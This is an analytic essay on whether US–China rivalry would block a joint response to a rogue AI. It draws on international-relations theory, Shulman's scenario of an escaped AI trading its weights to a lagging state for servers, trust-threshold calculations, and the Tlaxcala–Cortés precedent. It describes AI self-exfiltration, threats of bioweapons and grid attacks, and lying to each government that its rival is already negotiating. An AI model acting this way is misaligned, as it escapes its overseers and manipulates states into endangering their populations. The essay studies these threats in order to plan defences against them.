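# Whether US–China rivalry would prevent a joint response to a rogue AI

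## What a joint response would require and how rivalry could prevent it

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with those of the people it should serve. It is a rogue AI if it also acts outside the control of its developer and of any government. Much of the writing on AI risk is about how to keep a rogue AI from arising. A narrower question is how states would behave if one did, and in particular whether US–China rivalry would stop the two countries from acting against it together.

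Suppose a rogue AI has copied its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from its developer's data centre to rented machines in America, China and elsewhere, and is now running on them. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so deleting one copy achieves little. Washington can order companies to switch off machines in Virginia but not in Shenzhen, and Beijing has the opposite problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that a system far cleverer than people could easily spread this way. They think the only chance to stop it would come before it reached that level, which would leave governments little time.

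A joint response is coordinated action by rival states to contain or shut down a rogue AI. It would need at least four things:

- Shared evidence. Each government has to show the other enough of what it knows to establish that the AI is acting for itself, and that no state is behind it.
- Cut network links, so that the AI cannot copy itself to new machines faster than people find the old ones.
- Data centres shut down, including some that run hospitals, banks or military systems alongside the AI.
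- Refusal of the AI's offers, by every government that could give it shelter.

A joint response would involve many countries, but the United States and China matter most because they have most of the large clusters of advanced chips that the strongest models need. An AI that lost its machines everywhere else could keep running at full strength in either country and spread again from there. Force would be a poor alternative if either refused to cooperate. Both states have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's AI programme while that programme still looks harmless.

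### The argument in premises

The argument that rivalry would defeat a joint response has five premises:

1. Neither the United States nor China can contain the rogue AI alone, so both must act.
2. They can act in time only if they have prepared together beforehand.
3. Their rivalry keeps them from preparing together.
4. Once the crisis starts, their rivalry leads at least one of them to withhold evidence, to disbelieve the other's, or to refuse its share of the cost.
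5. The AI can offer one of them an advantage over the other, and that government will take it.

These five premises together imply that rivalry would prevent a joint response. Not all five are necessary, however, because rivalry could prevent the response in three different ways.

The states may never prepare together (premises 1, 2 and 3). This version requires only that years pass without common plans, and there is some evidence for it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that competition has reduced international coordination on AI to declarations without force. Governments have planned on their own. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME for *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) that he started a classified planning process in 2022, in which American officials tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves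 in an AI race. The weak point of this version is premise 2, since states sometimes improvise well.

The US and Chinese governments may fail to act together once the crisis starts (premises 1 and 4). Even good preparation might not help, because the failure would come from what each side believes and fears during the critical days or weeks. It could happen without either government wanting anything from the AI.

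Rivalry could also prevent a joint response if one state sides with the AI (premises 1 and 5). This scenario has the most demanding conditions. The AI must be able to reach a government, deliver something of value and be believed, and the government must judge that living with the AI is better than living with its rival's lead.

A reply to one version of the argument does not answer the others. For example, evidence that no government would ever bargain with a rogue AI would not show whether Washington and Beijing could agree within a week on which data centres to close.

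### Relative gains

Relative gains are what a state wins or loses compared with its rival. A deal that benefits both sides may still fail if one expects the other to gain more. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) made this a central point in the study of international relations. Grieco was responding to scholars who held that international institutions could help states cooperate even with no authority above them. He argued that they had misunderstood how the lack of such an authority makes states unwilling to cooperate, since a partner may later become an enemy.

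A relative loss does not always prevent an agreement. In 1993, India signed an agreement with China about their disputed border that reaffirmed a status quo China had largely imposed after 1962. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, which *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) counts as a relative loss for India, whatever goodwill followed.

Containing a rogue AI would rarely burden both countries equally. If most of the affected machines were in the United States and the American government switched them off, the United States would lose computing power while China kept its own. Washington might then ask for a matching sacrifice that Beijing saw no reason to make.

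How much this would matter depends on what a lead is good for. Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face rather than to a fixed taste for being ahead. A state worries about its rival's larger share when the rival could later use that share to threaten it with force. Experts disagree about whether a lead in AI could be used this way. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine" on which the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise its opponents' defences. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would give no state a reliable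 first strike or a perfect defence against nuclear attack. If Fearon is right, a nuclear state could lose computing power for a few months without endangering its security, but it may not be able to if the dominance doctrine is right.

Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors much more than among many. They could therefore hinder a response that depends mainly on the US and China. But Snidal also found that the effect is much weaker when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by holding back whatever the other does, although both lose if both hold back. Containing a rogue AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma. If both states must act for containment to work, a state that holds back keeps its data centres but is also left with the rogue AI.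 A government that understood this would want to act as long as it expected the other to act too. The whole argument assumes that neither state can succeed alone, and this also removes part of the temptation to leave the work to the other. The remaining question is whether each government sees the danger and trusts the other to do its part.

### Wedge strategies

The obstacles so far come from the states themselves, but a rogue AI could also try to create them. One way would be a wedge strategy, an attempt to prevent, split or weaken a hostile coalition by turning its members against each other. Timothy Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the wedge strategies likely to have large effects rely on selective accommodation, in which the divider gives concessions or compensation to one potential opponent to detach it from the rest.

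Crawford's example of an aggressor doing this is Germany's accommodation of the Soviet Union in 1939. Hitler offered Stalin a share of eastern Europe, and Germany could then invade Poland without having to fight the Soviet Union in addition to Britain and France. Germany attacked the Soviet Union less than two years later.

In 1939 Hitler needed Stalin only to stay out of the coalition against him, not to fight on his side. Crawford notes that expansionist states try to get potential opponents to leave the fighting to others, to hide, or to join the stronger side, and any of these would help them. This makes the third version of the argument less far-fetched than it first sounds. A government could help the AI without becoming its ally, by being slow to close its data centres in return for something it wanted.

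The inducement could also be a threat. Yasuhiro Izumikawa points out that many wedge strategies in history have relied on coercion, and argues that dividers usually prefer rewards but turn to threats when a target's alignment puts them in grave danger. An AI facing shutdown would be in that position, and it might threaten the power grid of whichever country moved against it first. All of this work concerns states, though, and others can judge a state that offers a bargain by its territory, history and reputation. It is less clear what a government could use to judge an offer of help from an AI.

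### The common-enemy intuition

Many people's first objection to the argument is that rivals unite when they face a common enemy. President Ronald Reagan made this point to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at their Geneva summit in November 1985. According to the American record of a dinner there, Arensburger and Hopkins's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), Reagan told the guests that news of an alien attack, approaching on Halley's Comet, would unite all the peoples of the world. Two weeks later, in *Remarks to the Students and Faculty at Fallston High School* (1985), Reagan said he had told Gorbachev in private that the two countries would forget "all the little local differences" between them if they faced a threat from another planet.

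Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War* recounts a 2009 interview in which Gorbachev said that Reagan had asked whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev replied that there was no doubt about it, and Reagan promised the same.

It is hard to know how seriously either man meant this, and making the promise required no sacrifice. The story is more useful for its assumptions, which are that both sides recognise the enemy, believe each other, and prefer joint safety to advantage.

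A rogue AI would be harder to recognize than invaders on a comet, whom astronomers in both countries could see coming and nobody would suspect a rival government of sending. The AI would probably come out of a laboratory in one of the two countries, and its first hostile acts might look like an ordinary cyberattack by the other. Attribution, or establishing who or what carried out an attack, is already difficult between states. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that cyberattacks and sabotage could remain covert. Officials may also be reluctant to recognize the danger. Current and former White House insiders told TIME in 2025 that the administration considered losing its technological lead to China a bigger danger than AI escaping human control.

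Convincing the other government is harder still, because good evidence may give away secrets. To convince Beijing that a model had escaped, Washington might have to reveal how the model works, where it ran and how American agencies were tracking it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in that collection, make a similar point about arms control for AI, where checking compliance would mean intrusive monitoring of military and economic secrets. In a 1987 speech to a Moscow forum on a nuclear-free world, Gorbachev called it wrong in principle to wait for trust before starting joint projects, since trust grows out of common endeavours. If that is correct, two governments that had failed to prepare together would enter the crisis without plans and without the shared work that might have led them to believe each other.

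A joint response requires states to prefer joint safety to their own advantage. Reagan's imagined aliens make that choice easier because they attack everybody and offer nobody a deal. Even so, in the speech at Fallston Reagan also said that he could no more negotiate away the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against ballistic missiles, than barter with his listeners' future. He saw the shield as protection, while Moscow saw it as an American advantage. A state can hold on to an advantage because it sincerely regards it as safety.

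### The rivalry in 2026

The current rivalry is mixed with restraint and some cooperation. President Trump says that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is leading China. Yet, as Rendall and colleagues note, Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Trump has also said he is not looking to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Defense Priorities' *Accommodation* (2026) reports that he stayed deliberately vague about a $14 billion arms sale to the island that Congress had approved in January. In September the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel for warnings of serious AI incidents.

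Some researchers doubt that there is a race for AI dominance, or at least that China is taking part in one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies did much of the promoting. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces the story through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings, where it has served as an argument against regulation. Rendall and colleagues largely agree, and find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. By contrast, a Hoover Institution working paper (2026) treats a "barely controlled" AI race between the two superpowers as fact.

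The objection weakens premise 5, because a Chinese government that is not seeking dominance through AI has less reason to accept a rogue AI's help in getting it. It does less to weaken the other premises. Ó hÉigeartaigh challenges the idea of a race for AI dominance, but the dispute over Taiwan would remain without such a race. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, whatever its origin. In a crisis, governments act on what they believe, so US officials who were sure that China was racing them might well dismiss a Chinese warning about an escaped AI as a trick to make them switch off their own data centres.

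## An AI's offer of help to a country that is behind

A government that sided with a rogue AI would damage a joint response more than one that merely hesitated. Siding with the AI also sounds like the least likely failure. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, explained how it could happen in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

### Shulman's argument

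The argument begins with distrust between the great powers. Shulman expects advanced AI to speed up industry, including weapons production, so much that a major power that missed the expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it. A lagging power, meaning a state that is behind the leader in AI and fears domination if the gap grows, would give a lot for the newest systems, but its rival has strong reason not to sell them.

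An escaped AI can offer a country that is behind a more advanced AI system by handing over its own weights. Those weights contain the results of research that the leading country has kept secret, and Carl Shulman told Dwarkesh Patel that this intellectual property may be worth as much as the planet.

The AI lacks a safe place to run. Shulman gives the example of a model whose weights fill 80 terabytes. The leading Nvidia chips of 2023 held 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory each, so a single copy would need 500 to 1,000 of them. He thinks large clusters are easy to identify and therefore vulnerable, especially early on, before the AI has compressed itself into smaller models or designed its own chips. A friendly government could provide the machines, the workers to build more, and protection from anyone trying to switch them off.

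In Shulman's example, the United States and its allies lead, and the AI offers the leaders of North Korea, Russia or China technology that would let them catch up. In return, it asks for workers and for server farms under its own control. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes the same kind of trade with a company: a misaligned AI might escape to its owner's competitor in return for some resources or a little freedom.

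Finally, the AI can point out that if this government refuses, the leading powers will carry on regardless and another government may take the deal. A government that would refuse if all the others did might still accept for fear of being the only one to refuse.

The argument applies to a limited period, when an AI has to act early and has something to offer governments but nowhere safe to operate. An AI that nobody has noticed may do better to stay hidden while people build its infrastructure, which is Shulman's central case. Salib and Goldstein think the most powerful systems may need nothing from humans.

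Shulman adds that the AI could combine offers with threats. It might release a biological weapon after developing countermeasures, so that only those who surrendered would survive. It might threaten to kill individual leaders whose movements it had learned by hacking. Rendall and colleagues also expect that an AI could seek bargaining leverage by breaking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information. Threats make the same offer more attractive by making refusal worse. But a government that has just seen the AI spread a plague has less reason to believe its promises.

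Patel objected that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He could imagine the AI tricking a government, for instance by posing as a Japanese crime syndicate that wanted to rent servers. But he hoped that even China or Russia would turn down such a "faustian bargain" if they knew they were dealing with an AI.

"One might hope that," Shulman replied, and then listed arguments the AI could make. It could say that it never elected the officials whose rules it is supposed to obey, that it has nothing against people, and that it would give up little by keeping them alive or giving its partners a better deal afterwards. It could add that if this government declines, another may accept. Shulman assumes that the AI would negotiate better than the best human politicians and know far more about its counterparts, but not that it could talk anyone into anything. Later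 in the interview, he says that people often resist persuasion. He also mentions Cortés, whose local allies made up most of the forces that overthrew the Aztecs.

Patel's objection is convincing for a government that compares the deal with its current situation and finds that situation tolerable. Shulman's reply is about a government that expects to end up at the mercy of either its rival or the AI. That government could choose the AI without being stupid, if it trusted the AI enough. How much trust it would need depends mainly on what it expects its rival to do.

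### How much trust would it take?

Suppose a country that is behind must accept or refuse an AI's offer of help, and rates the results from 0 to 100. The numbers are only illustrative. Accepting is worth 80 if the AI keeps its word and 0 if it betrays the country. Refusing is worth 70 if the rival also refuses, because the country is still behind but neither state has helped the AI. Refusing is worth only 10 if the rival accepts, because the country then faces a rival armed by the AI.

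Let p be the chance that the AI keeps its word and q the chance that the rival accepts. Accepting pays when

80p > 70(1 − q) + 10q

If the government is sure that its rival will refuse, q is 0 and it needs to be more than 87.5% confident in the AI to accept its offer. If the rival is equally likely to accept or refuse, refusing is worth 40 to the government and the required confidence falls to 50%. If the government is sure that its rival will accept, 12.5% is enough, even though the AI is no more trustworthy than before.

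An AI that wanted a government's help could therefore try to raise q instead of p. It could tell Beijing that Washington was already negotiating, and tell Washington the same about Beijing. Neither government could easily check the claim, because secret talks with an AI don't involve troop movements that satellites could detect.

Suppose both states face these payoffs and each thinks the AI has a 50% chance of keeping its word. Accepting is then worth 40 to each. Each does better to refuse if the other refuses (70 against 40) and to accept if the other accepts (40 against 10). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Joint refusal is better for both states, but joint acceptance is also stable, because neither gains by backing out alone. This holds as long as both states put the chance that the AI keeps its word between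 12.5% and 87.5%.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thinks it farfetched that two states in a stag hunt would miss the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk to each other. It is harder to say whether they could believe each other.

### What the example leaves out

Most importantly, the example omits the harm that an AI that betrays the rival would probably do to the refuser too. It gives the refuser 10 whatever the AI does to the rival, but the refuser might end up with nothing if the AI took over the rival's factories and army.

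In the example, this can make a government more willing to accept, even though it makes the AI more dangerous. If the government expects to lose everything because its rival accepts, it loses nothing more by accepting too. Lowering the 10 to 0 does not change the result when the rival is certain to refuse. With a 50% chance that the rival accepts, the required trust falls from 50% to 44%, and if the rival is certain to accept, any trust at all is enough.

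This assumes that refusing alone is futile. If a country that refuses alone can hold out, or can help defeat the AI later, refusing is worth more than 10. If it were worth 40, a government certain that its rival would accept would need to be more than 50% confident in the AI before accepting too. The case for taking the AI's side is much weaker if one state can contain or survive the AI without the other.

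The value assumed for accepting may also be too high. Much of what a lagging power wants from the AI is an advantage over its rival, which disappears if the rival gets the same help. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds a related effect in a model of bargaining between humans and AI. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. Two governments with similar data centres would be close to that position. If accepting is worth 40 instead of 80 when the rival also accepts, a government needs 67% trust when the rival has an even chance of accepting and 25% when it is certain that the rival will accept.

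The table shows how much trust in the AI a government would need in each case.

| Chance that the rival accepts | Original numbers | Refusing alone is worth 0 | Accepting is worth 40 if both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 100% | 12.5% | 0% | 25% |

Required trust falls as the rival becomes more likely to accept in all three versions, although the size of the fall varies a lot.

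If the AI could reduce the value of joint refusal from 70 to 30, for example by threatening both countries' power grids, then 37.5% trust in the AI would be enough for a government to accept its offer, even if that government was sure its rival would refuse. A rival that discovered the deal might retaliate by sabotaging the data centres, which would make accepting worth less than 80 and raise the level of trust needed.

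The example also treats each government as one person with one estimate of p. A president, a general staff and an intelligence service might disagree about the AI, and the AI could look for the most receptive of them.

### Why believe an AI that will soon be stronger?

So far p has been a given number. The bargaining theory of war offers reasons to think that it should be low.

In this theory, war is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a peaceful division that both prefer to fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with roughly human abilities. If two sides have equal chances of winning and the war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, each can expect 40% from fighting. Both should then prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

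One of Fearon's explanations for why they may fight anyway is the commitment problem. Two sides have difficulty making a bargain when one will later be strong enough to break it without penalty, since no authority above them can enforce it. They may understand each other's aims perfectly and still be unable to agree, because the weaker side knows what the stronger one will be able to demand later.

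An example with invented numbers shows how this works in Fearon's model. Suppose that a state and an AI are in conflict over everything in the country, which is worth 1 a year. The state values each year at 90% of the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. If the state fights this year, it has an 80% chance of defeating the AI and will lose 1 in the fighting, so fighting now is worth 7. Next year its chance of winning falls to 20%, and fighting is worth only 1. From then on, the AI needs to leave the state only a share worth 1 in total.

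Even if the AI gives the state everything this year, peace is therefore worth only 1.9 to the state (1 now, plus 90% of 1 later), so the state should fight. An offer of three quarters of the country's value every year would be worth 7.5, which is better than fighting, but nothing would make the AI keep to those terms once it was stronger. Fearon's point is that a declining side can have reason to fight just because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

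Goldstein argues that this problem would be unusually severe with AI. More data and computing power make AI systems steadily better, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. Some bargains would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI, and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it, so it is hard to find a compromise that preserves the balance. A lagging country that gave the AI server farms in exchange for help would have the same difficulty, since each one would make the AI stronger.

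The host has a hold over the AI only as long as the AI needs its help. In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people gives them at most the share of its output that it would lose without their cooperation. If it could produce 90% of that output on its own, it would leave them no more than 10% of the resources. Once the AI could produce everything on its own, the host's only leverage would be the damage the host could still do.

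This supports Patel's hope that governments would refuse. But Goldstein treats humanity as a single side, and the conclusion can change when there are two rival states. Suppose the state's 80% chance of defeating the AI this year, in the numbers above, depended on its rival's help. If the rival shelters the AI instead and the chance is already down to 20%, fighting now is worth 1. A year of generous treatment, followed by the least the AI can get away with giving, is worth up to 1.9. The state may then do better to accept the bargain, even if it expects the AI to worsen the terms later.

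A lagging power also faces a commitment problem, because the leading state cannot easily make a credible promise not to exploit its lead. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The lagging government would be comparing two unenforceable promises, one from its rival and one from the AI. If it thought its rival would come to dominate it, it might value joint refusal at 40 instead of 70. It would then need only 50% trust in the AI to accept its offer, even if it was certain that the rival would refuse. However, it has decades of experience with its rival and none with the AI.

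### Gifts and instalments

Shulman accepts that there would be trust issues, but suggests that the AI could hand over things with immediate benefits that the government could verify. It might supply a list of flaws in a rival's military software, or a design for a better battery, and the government's engineers could test either before giving anything in return.

A gift of this kind would show that the AI was capable, but it would be much weaker evidence that the AI would keep its word. Fearon argues that a signal between states reveals how determined the sender is only if it requires enough sacrifice that a less determined state might not send it. An AI that planned to betray its host would willingly send useful gifts first. Salib and Goldstein give the example of CICERO, which Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy. It did well partly because it persuaded human players to form alliances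 with it and then broke them. Although this was only a game, it shows that an AI can be a useful ally for a while and still be unreliable.

Some of the technology an AI offers would also be hard to check. Patel recalled that Ken Thompson, who co-developed the Unix operating system, showed an audience how he had given himself secret access to Unix machines. Shulman worries that systems designed by hostile AIs could be vulnerable from the bottom up. A government could test a new battery within days, but it might never be sure that a new chip design or missile guidance system had no hidden flaw.

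The two sides could instead trade in small instalments, such as one shipment of servers for one piece of technology, so that neither risks much at a time. Writing about relations between humans and AIs in general, Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that if AIs had the legal right to make contracts and own property, many small trades could make continued peace worth more to both sides than attack.

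This works only if cheating leads to a later loss. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A policy of cooperating until the other cheats does not protect either of them, however long they expect to live near each other, because the first betrayal kills. Mohseni objects to Salib and Goldstein's proposal on similar grounds, arguing that a right to trade restrains the AI only while it gains more from further trade than from defecting.

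Instalments can also be dangerous even if the AI never breaks an agreement. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where each piece makes its owner stronger in the next round. If the pieces can be small enough, war does not occur, because there is always some concession that the state under pressure prefers to fighting. If each piece adds little to the chance of winning a war, these concessions lead to a stable division, but if it adds a lot, they gradually eliminate the weaker side, or nearly so.

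Computing power could well be of the second kind for an AI, since more of it would let the AI run more copies at once and do research faster. A host government could stop the shipments at any time, but sending one more might always look better than stopping. A single delivery might matter far more than the rest, for example if it let the AI make its own chips. In Fearon's model, such a jump in power can lead to war, because no small concession is available.

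Checkable gifts and instalments therefore help most while the host can still switch off everything it has supplied. They do little to solve the commitment problem, which concerns the later period when the host can no longer do so.

### What the two states could do beforehand

A government that distrusts the AI has good reason to refuse its help, but fear of a rival can outweigh that distrust. The most direct remedy is to lower q, the probability each state assigns to the other accepting, until both expect the other to refuse.

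Shulman thinks the major powers should give each other credible assurances in advance about racing to deploy AI for advantage. These assurances could also cover a rogue AI, with each power promising to refuse its offers and to tell the others about any approach it makes. The promise to report offers would be particularly useful because it would make it harder for the AI to convince one government that another was already negotiating.

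Promises alone might not lower q by much. A government that intended to accept the AI's offer would also promise to refuse it, since it would gain most as the AI's only partner. So talking might not settle the stag hunt as easily as Fearon expects, and each state would need some way to check whether the other was keeping its promise.

Inspection is easier for AI than for some other technologies because the strongest systems need many chips in one place. Shulman sees the concentrated chip supply chain mainly as an opportunity for global regulation before a crisis. Inspectors could look for undeclared clusters and check whether declared ones were running what their owners said. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices for AI chips that could let states verify some claims about each other's systems, or require several states' approval for large training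 runs. But controlling training would not stop an AI that has already escaped, so the rules would also have to cover which finished models may run on the chips.

Assurances would have to cover companies too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A promise by the White House might not reassure Beijing if an American company could still make its own arrangement with the AI.

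Such checks would expose secrets, as any arms control for AI would. A list of the data centres where a rogue AI might hide, for example, would also be useful for choosing targets to attack. Even joint safety research could hurt the leading country by improving its rival's AI, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns.

The leading state could also make joint refusal more attractive by sharing some of the benefits of its AI systems with the lagging state. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give up some of its new strength so that its rival has less reason to attack, and that European powers sometimes let each other make compensating gains for this purpose. In the worked example, raising the value of joint refusal from 70 to 78 increases the required trust at even odds from 50% to 55%. Cutting the chance that the rival accepts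 from 50% to 10% increases the required trust to 80%. In this example, reassurance about the rival's choice therefore raises the required trust much more than a larger share of the benefits does.

Either measure would have to come early. Mohseni argues that, while people can still halt an AI's development, they should build devices to bind it to future terms, because later terms will reflect its greater bargaining power. The two states would likewise have to promise each other to refuse the AI's offers before it approached either of them. After that, each would have to wonder whether the other had already made a deal with the AI and was promising to refuse as part of it.

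## Why Tlaxcala joined Cortés against the Aztecs

In the Spanish conquest of Mexico, which Shulman gave as a precedent, Tlaxcala accepted the outsider's help. It was a confederacy of four small kingdoms in the highlands east of what is now Mexico City. In 1519 it fought the Spanish adventurer Hernán Cortés for about two weeks and then joined him in the war that destroyed the Aztec empire.

### A war Tlaxcala was losing

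The Aztec empire was an alliance of the cities of Tenochtitlan, Tetzcoco and Tlacopan, with Tenochtitlan dominant. By 1519 the empire had been fighting Tlaxcala and its neighbours for nearly six decades. HistoryNet attributes the war's length to logistics. An Aztec army carried eight days' food, which gave it a reach of about 36 miles unless subject towns fed it on the way. That was enough to defeat a single city, but a confederacy could retreat into its own territory, where nobody would feed the attackers.

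The Aztecs therefore surrounded Tlaxcala and won over its allies. The neighbouring city of Huexotzinco joined the Aztecs in 1512 but returned to Tlaxcala's side in 1517. Cholula, a day's march away, joined the Aztecs a year or two before the Spaniards arrived. Cortés reports in *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* that Tlaxcalan envoys told him the encirclement had left them without salt or cotton, and that they preferred this to having a master. HistoryNet estimates that Tlaxcala was perhaps two decades from defeat.

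### The battles of September 1519

Cortés reached the border with about 300 Spaniards and found a small party of Tlaxcalans in his path. The anthropologist Ross Hassig suggests in *Xicotencatl* that the four kings probably disagreed about the strangers and used the party to test whether the Spaniards would attack. When Cortés's horsemen attacked, a hidden army of some 3,000 men ambushed them.

Several larger battles followed. Cortés wrote that more than 149,000 men attacked his camp in one of them. That is hardly credible, since Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* puts Tlaxcala's whole population at about 150,000. When fifty Tlaxcalans brought food to the camp, Cortés decided they were spies and cut off their hands. Spanish guns, crossbows and cavalry broke up the Tlaxcalan formations, but Cortés could not replace his losses. He soon had about 250 Spaniards left, most of them wounded,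 and HistoryNet calculates that his porters could have carried enough ammunition for only 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting. Hassig thinks Cortés would inevitably have been defeated if the Tlaxcalans had kept fighting.

The Tlaxcalans stopped fighting the Spaniards because their leaders disagreed about whether winning was worthwhile. Their own losses were high, and killing the Spaniards would only have returned them to the war with the Aztecs. They had also seen what Spanish weapons could do. Armies in the region tried to break the enemy's line and pour through the gap, which was difficult when both sides had the same arms. A few hundred Spaniards could make a gap for thousands of Tlaxcalans to pour through.

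Domestic politics also mattered, because two of Tlaxcala's four kingdoms were competing for first place. Maxixcatl ruled one, which had the main market. Xicotencatl the Younger commanded the army and governed the other for his blind father. Hassig argues that once one of them favoured war, the other was almost bound to favour peace. The council ordered Xicotencatl four times to stop fighting, then told his soldiers not to obey him. Maxixcatl's troops and those of Huexotzinco then left the battlefield. Hassig has to infer much of this, because the only first-hand accounts are Spanish and most date from years later.

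### Testing the new ally

The Spaniards entered Tlaxcala on 23 September, and the rulers gave them daughters in marriage, the usual way to seal an alliance. In October Cortés marched to Cholula and massacred its nobles. The Spaniards claimed they had uncovered a plot involving a hidden Aztec army. Hassig finds no evidence of such an army and thinks the Tlaxcalans prompted the attack. The massacre put friendly rulers back in charge of Cholula and made it hard for Cortés to settle with the Aztecs afterwards.

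The massacre at Cholula showed that the Spaniards would fight Tlaxcala's enemies, but not how they would treat Tlaxcala once they no longer needed it. Useful gifts from an AI would be a weak test of its intentions for the same reason.

Cortés was meanwhile dealing with both sides. Envoys from the Aztec ruler Moctezuma had offered him yearly tribute and warned him not to trust the Tlaxcalans, who in turn warned him about the Aztecs. "I was not a little pleased on seeing their want of harmony," Cortés told the emperor. He privately thanked each side for its advice and let each believe he preferred it to the other.

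### The decision to stay

In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out. By Hassig's count, Cortés had by then lost more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans. The survivors fled to Tlaxcala, whose leaders could have killed them or handed them over. Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* recounts that the new Aztec ruler, Cuitláhuac, offered to end the Aztec embargo if the Tlaxcalans broke with the Spaniards. Xicotencatl the Younger argued against continuing the alliance but was overruled.

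This choice was harder than the one in 1519, since Tlaxcala now had a competing offer and knew that the Spaniards could be beaten. But Cuitláhuac also had a commitment problem, because nothing would have prevented him from restoring the embargo once the Spaniards were dead. The Tlaxcalans used Cortés's weakness to demand a larger share of the gains and lordship over three other cities, including Cholula and Huexotzinco.

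The Tlaxcalans then cut the timber for the thirteen ships that Cortés needed on the lake around Tenochtitlan. A faction from Tetzcoco, one of the empire's own three cities, also joined him, which made him less dependent on Tlaxcala. In 1521 Cortés hanged Xicotencatl for desertion. Hassig doubts the charge and thinks Cortés wanted to remove a possible opponent.

Estimates of the Tlaxcalan forces vary. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* says that Xicotencatl led 10,000 men to the war in 1521, while chroniclers cited by Hassig give 60,000. HistoryNet estimates that Spaniards made up at most about 1% of the forces fighting the Aztecs in the final stage. Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521.

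### Was it a reasonable choice?

The Tlaxcalans knew the Aztecs well and had first-hand experience of Spanish weapons. They could count the Spaniards in front of them, but they couldn't know how many more would come later, or that another Spanish expedition would bring smallpox to central Mexico in 1520.

The Tlaxcalans also misjudged what kind of power Spain was. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that empires in the region ruled indirectly. They established dominance and collected taxes, but did not try to run their subjects' politics, religion or economy. Spain was beginning to build an empire that did, which its allies did not expect.

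Tlaxcala's decision in 1519 seems reasonable given what its leaders knew. Refusing meant going back to a war they were losing. Even in hindsight, it is unclear whether killing Cortés would have saved them, because smallpox came with a larger expedition sent to arrest him. More Spaniards would probably have followed whatever Tlaxcala did.

### What Tlaxcala got

After the war, the Tlaxcalans asked the Spanish crown for rewards and received a long list of privileges. In his 1953 lecture *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, the historian Charles Gibson found that many were only honorific and that others lapsed quickly or never took effect. The most important one exempted Tlaxcala from tribute, yet its people paid tribute every year from 1521. They also had to work on projects outside their province, such as Puebla's cathedral, despite being exempt. Epidemics reduced the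 population, as they did elsewhere.

The leaders did better for a time. Around 1550 a strong native council governed the province and kept Spanish settlers at a distance. In 1552 the council discussed sending a delegation to the emperor and ordered a painting of the conquest for him, according to minutes quoted in Marshall's *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*. Gibson notes that Tlaxcala's petitions seem to have left out the battles of 1519. He has the impression that the nobles sometimes almost exploited the Spaniards, but he does not say this of commoners.

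By the end of the century there were more Spaniards and far fewer native people. Settlers took land despite royal orders, and their cattle ruined crops. The province could not pay its tribute, so native officials went to prison and government stopped for months. The Tlaxcalans still kept defending their status. Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes a record of their royal concessions dated 1732–1808.

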